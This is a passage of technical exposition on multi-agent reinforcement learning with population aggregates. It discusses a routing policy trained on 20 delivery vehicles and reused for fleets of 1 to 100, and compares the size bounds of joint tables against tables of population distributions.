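An aggregate can mislead when the population changes, since a total of 20 units is two each for ten households but 0.2 each for a hundred. V-learning also has trouble with households that join late, because they have no old policies to replay. SALT avoids both problems. Pezzetti and colleagues trained it with 20 delivery vehicles on a map of southern Manhattan and used it unchanged for fleets of 1 to 100. Compared with fixed shortest-path routes, it cut travel time by a median of 15% for one vehicle and 21% for a hundred. This works because the vehicles in the simulation don't slow each other down. If they did, a policy trained with 20 could be wrong for 100.

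Judged by theoretical bounds, an aggregate with too many values can look worse than no aggregate at all. Anand and colleagues give bounds that grow like z^N for a joint table and N^z for a table of population distributions, where z is the number of combinations of an agent's state and action. With 13 battery levels and three purchases, z is 39, and by their rule the joint table is smaller for up to 40 households. It looks smaller only because the N^z bound overcounts the distributions, which never outnumber the joint lists. With 40 households, both tables are far too large to fill anyway. In the routing game, the model that received all 400 entries of the population distribution did worse on average than the one that learned a smaller summary, although the 400 entries contain all the information in the summary.
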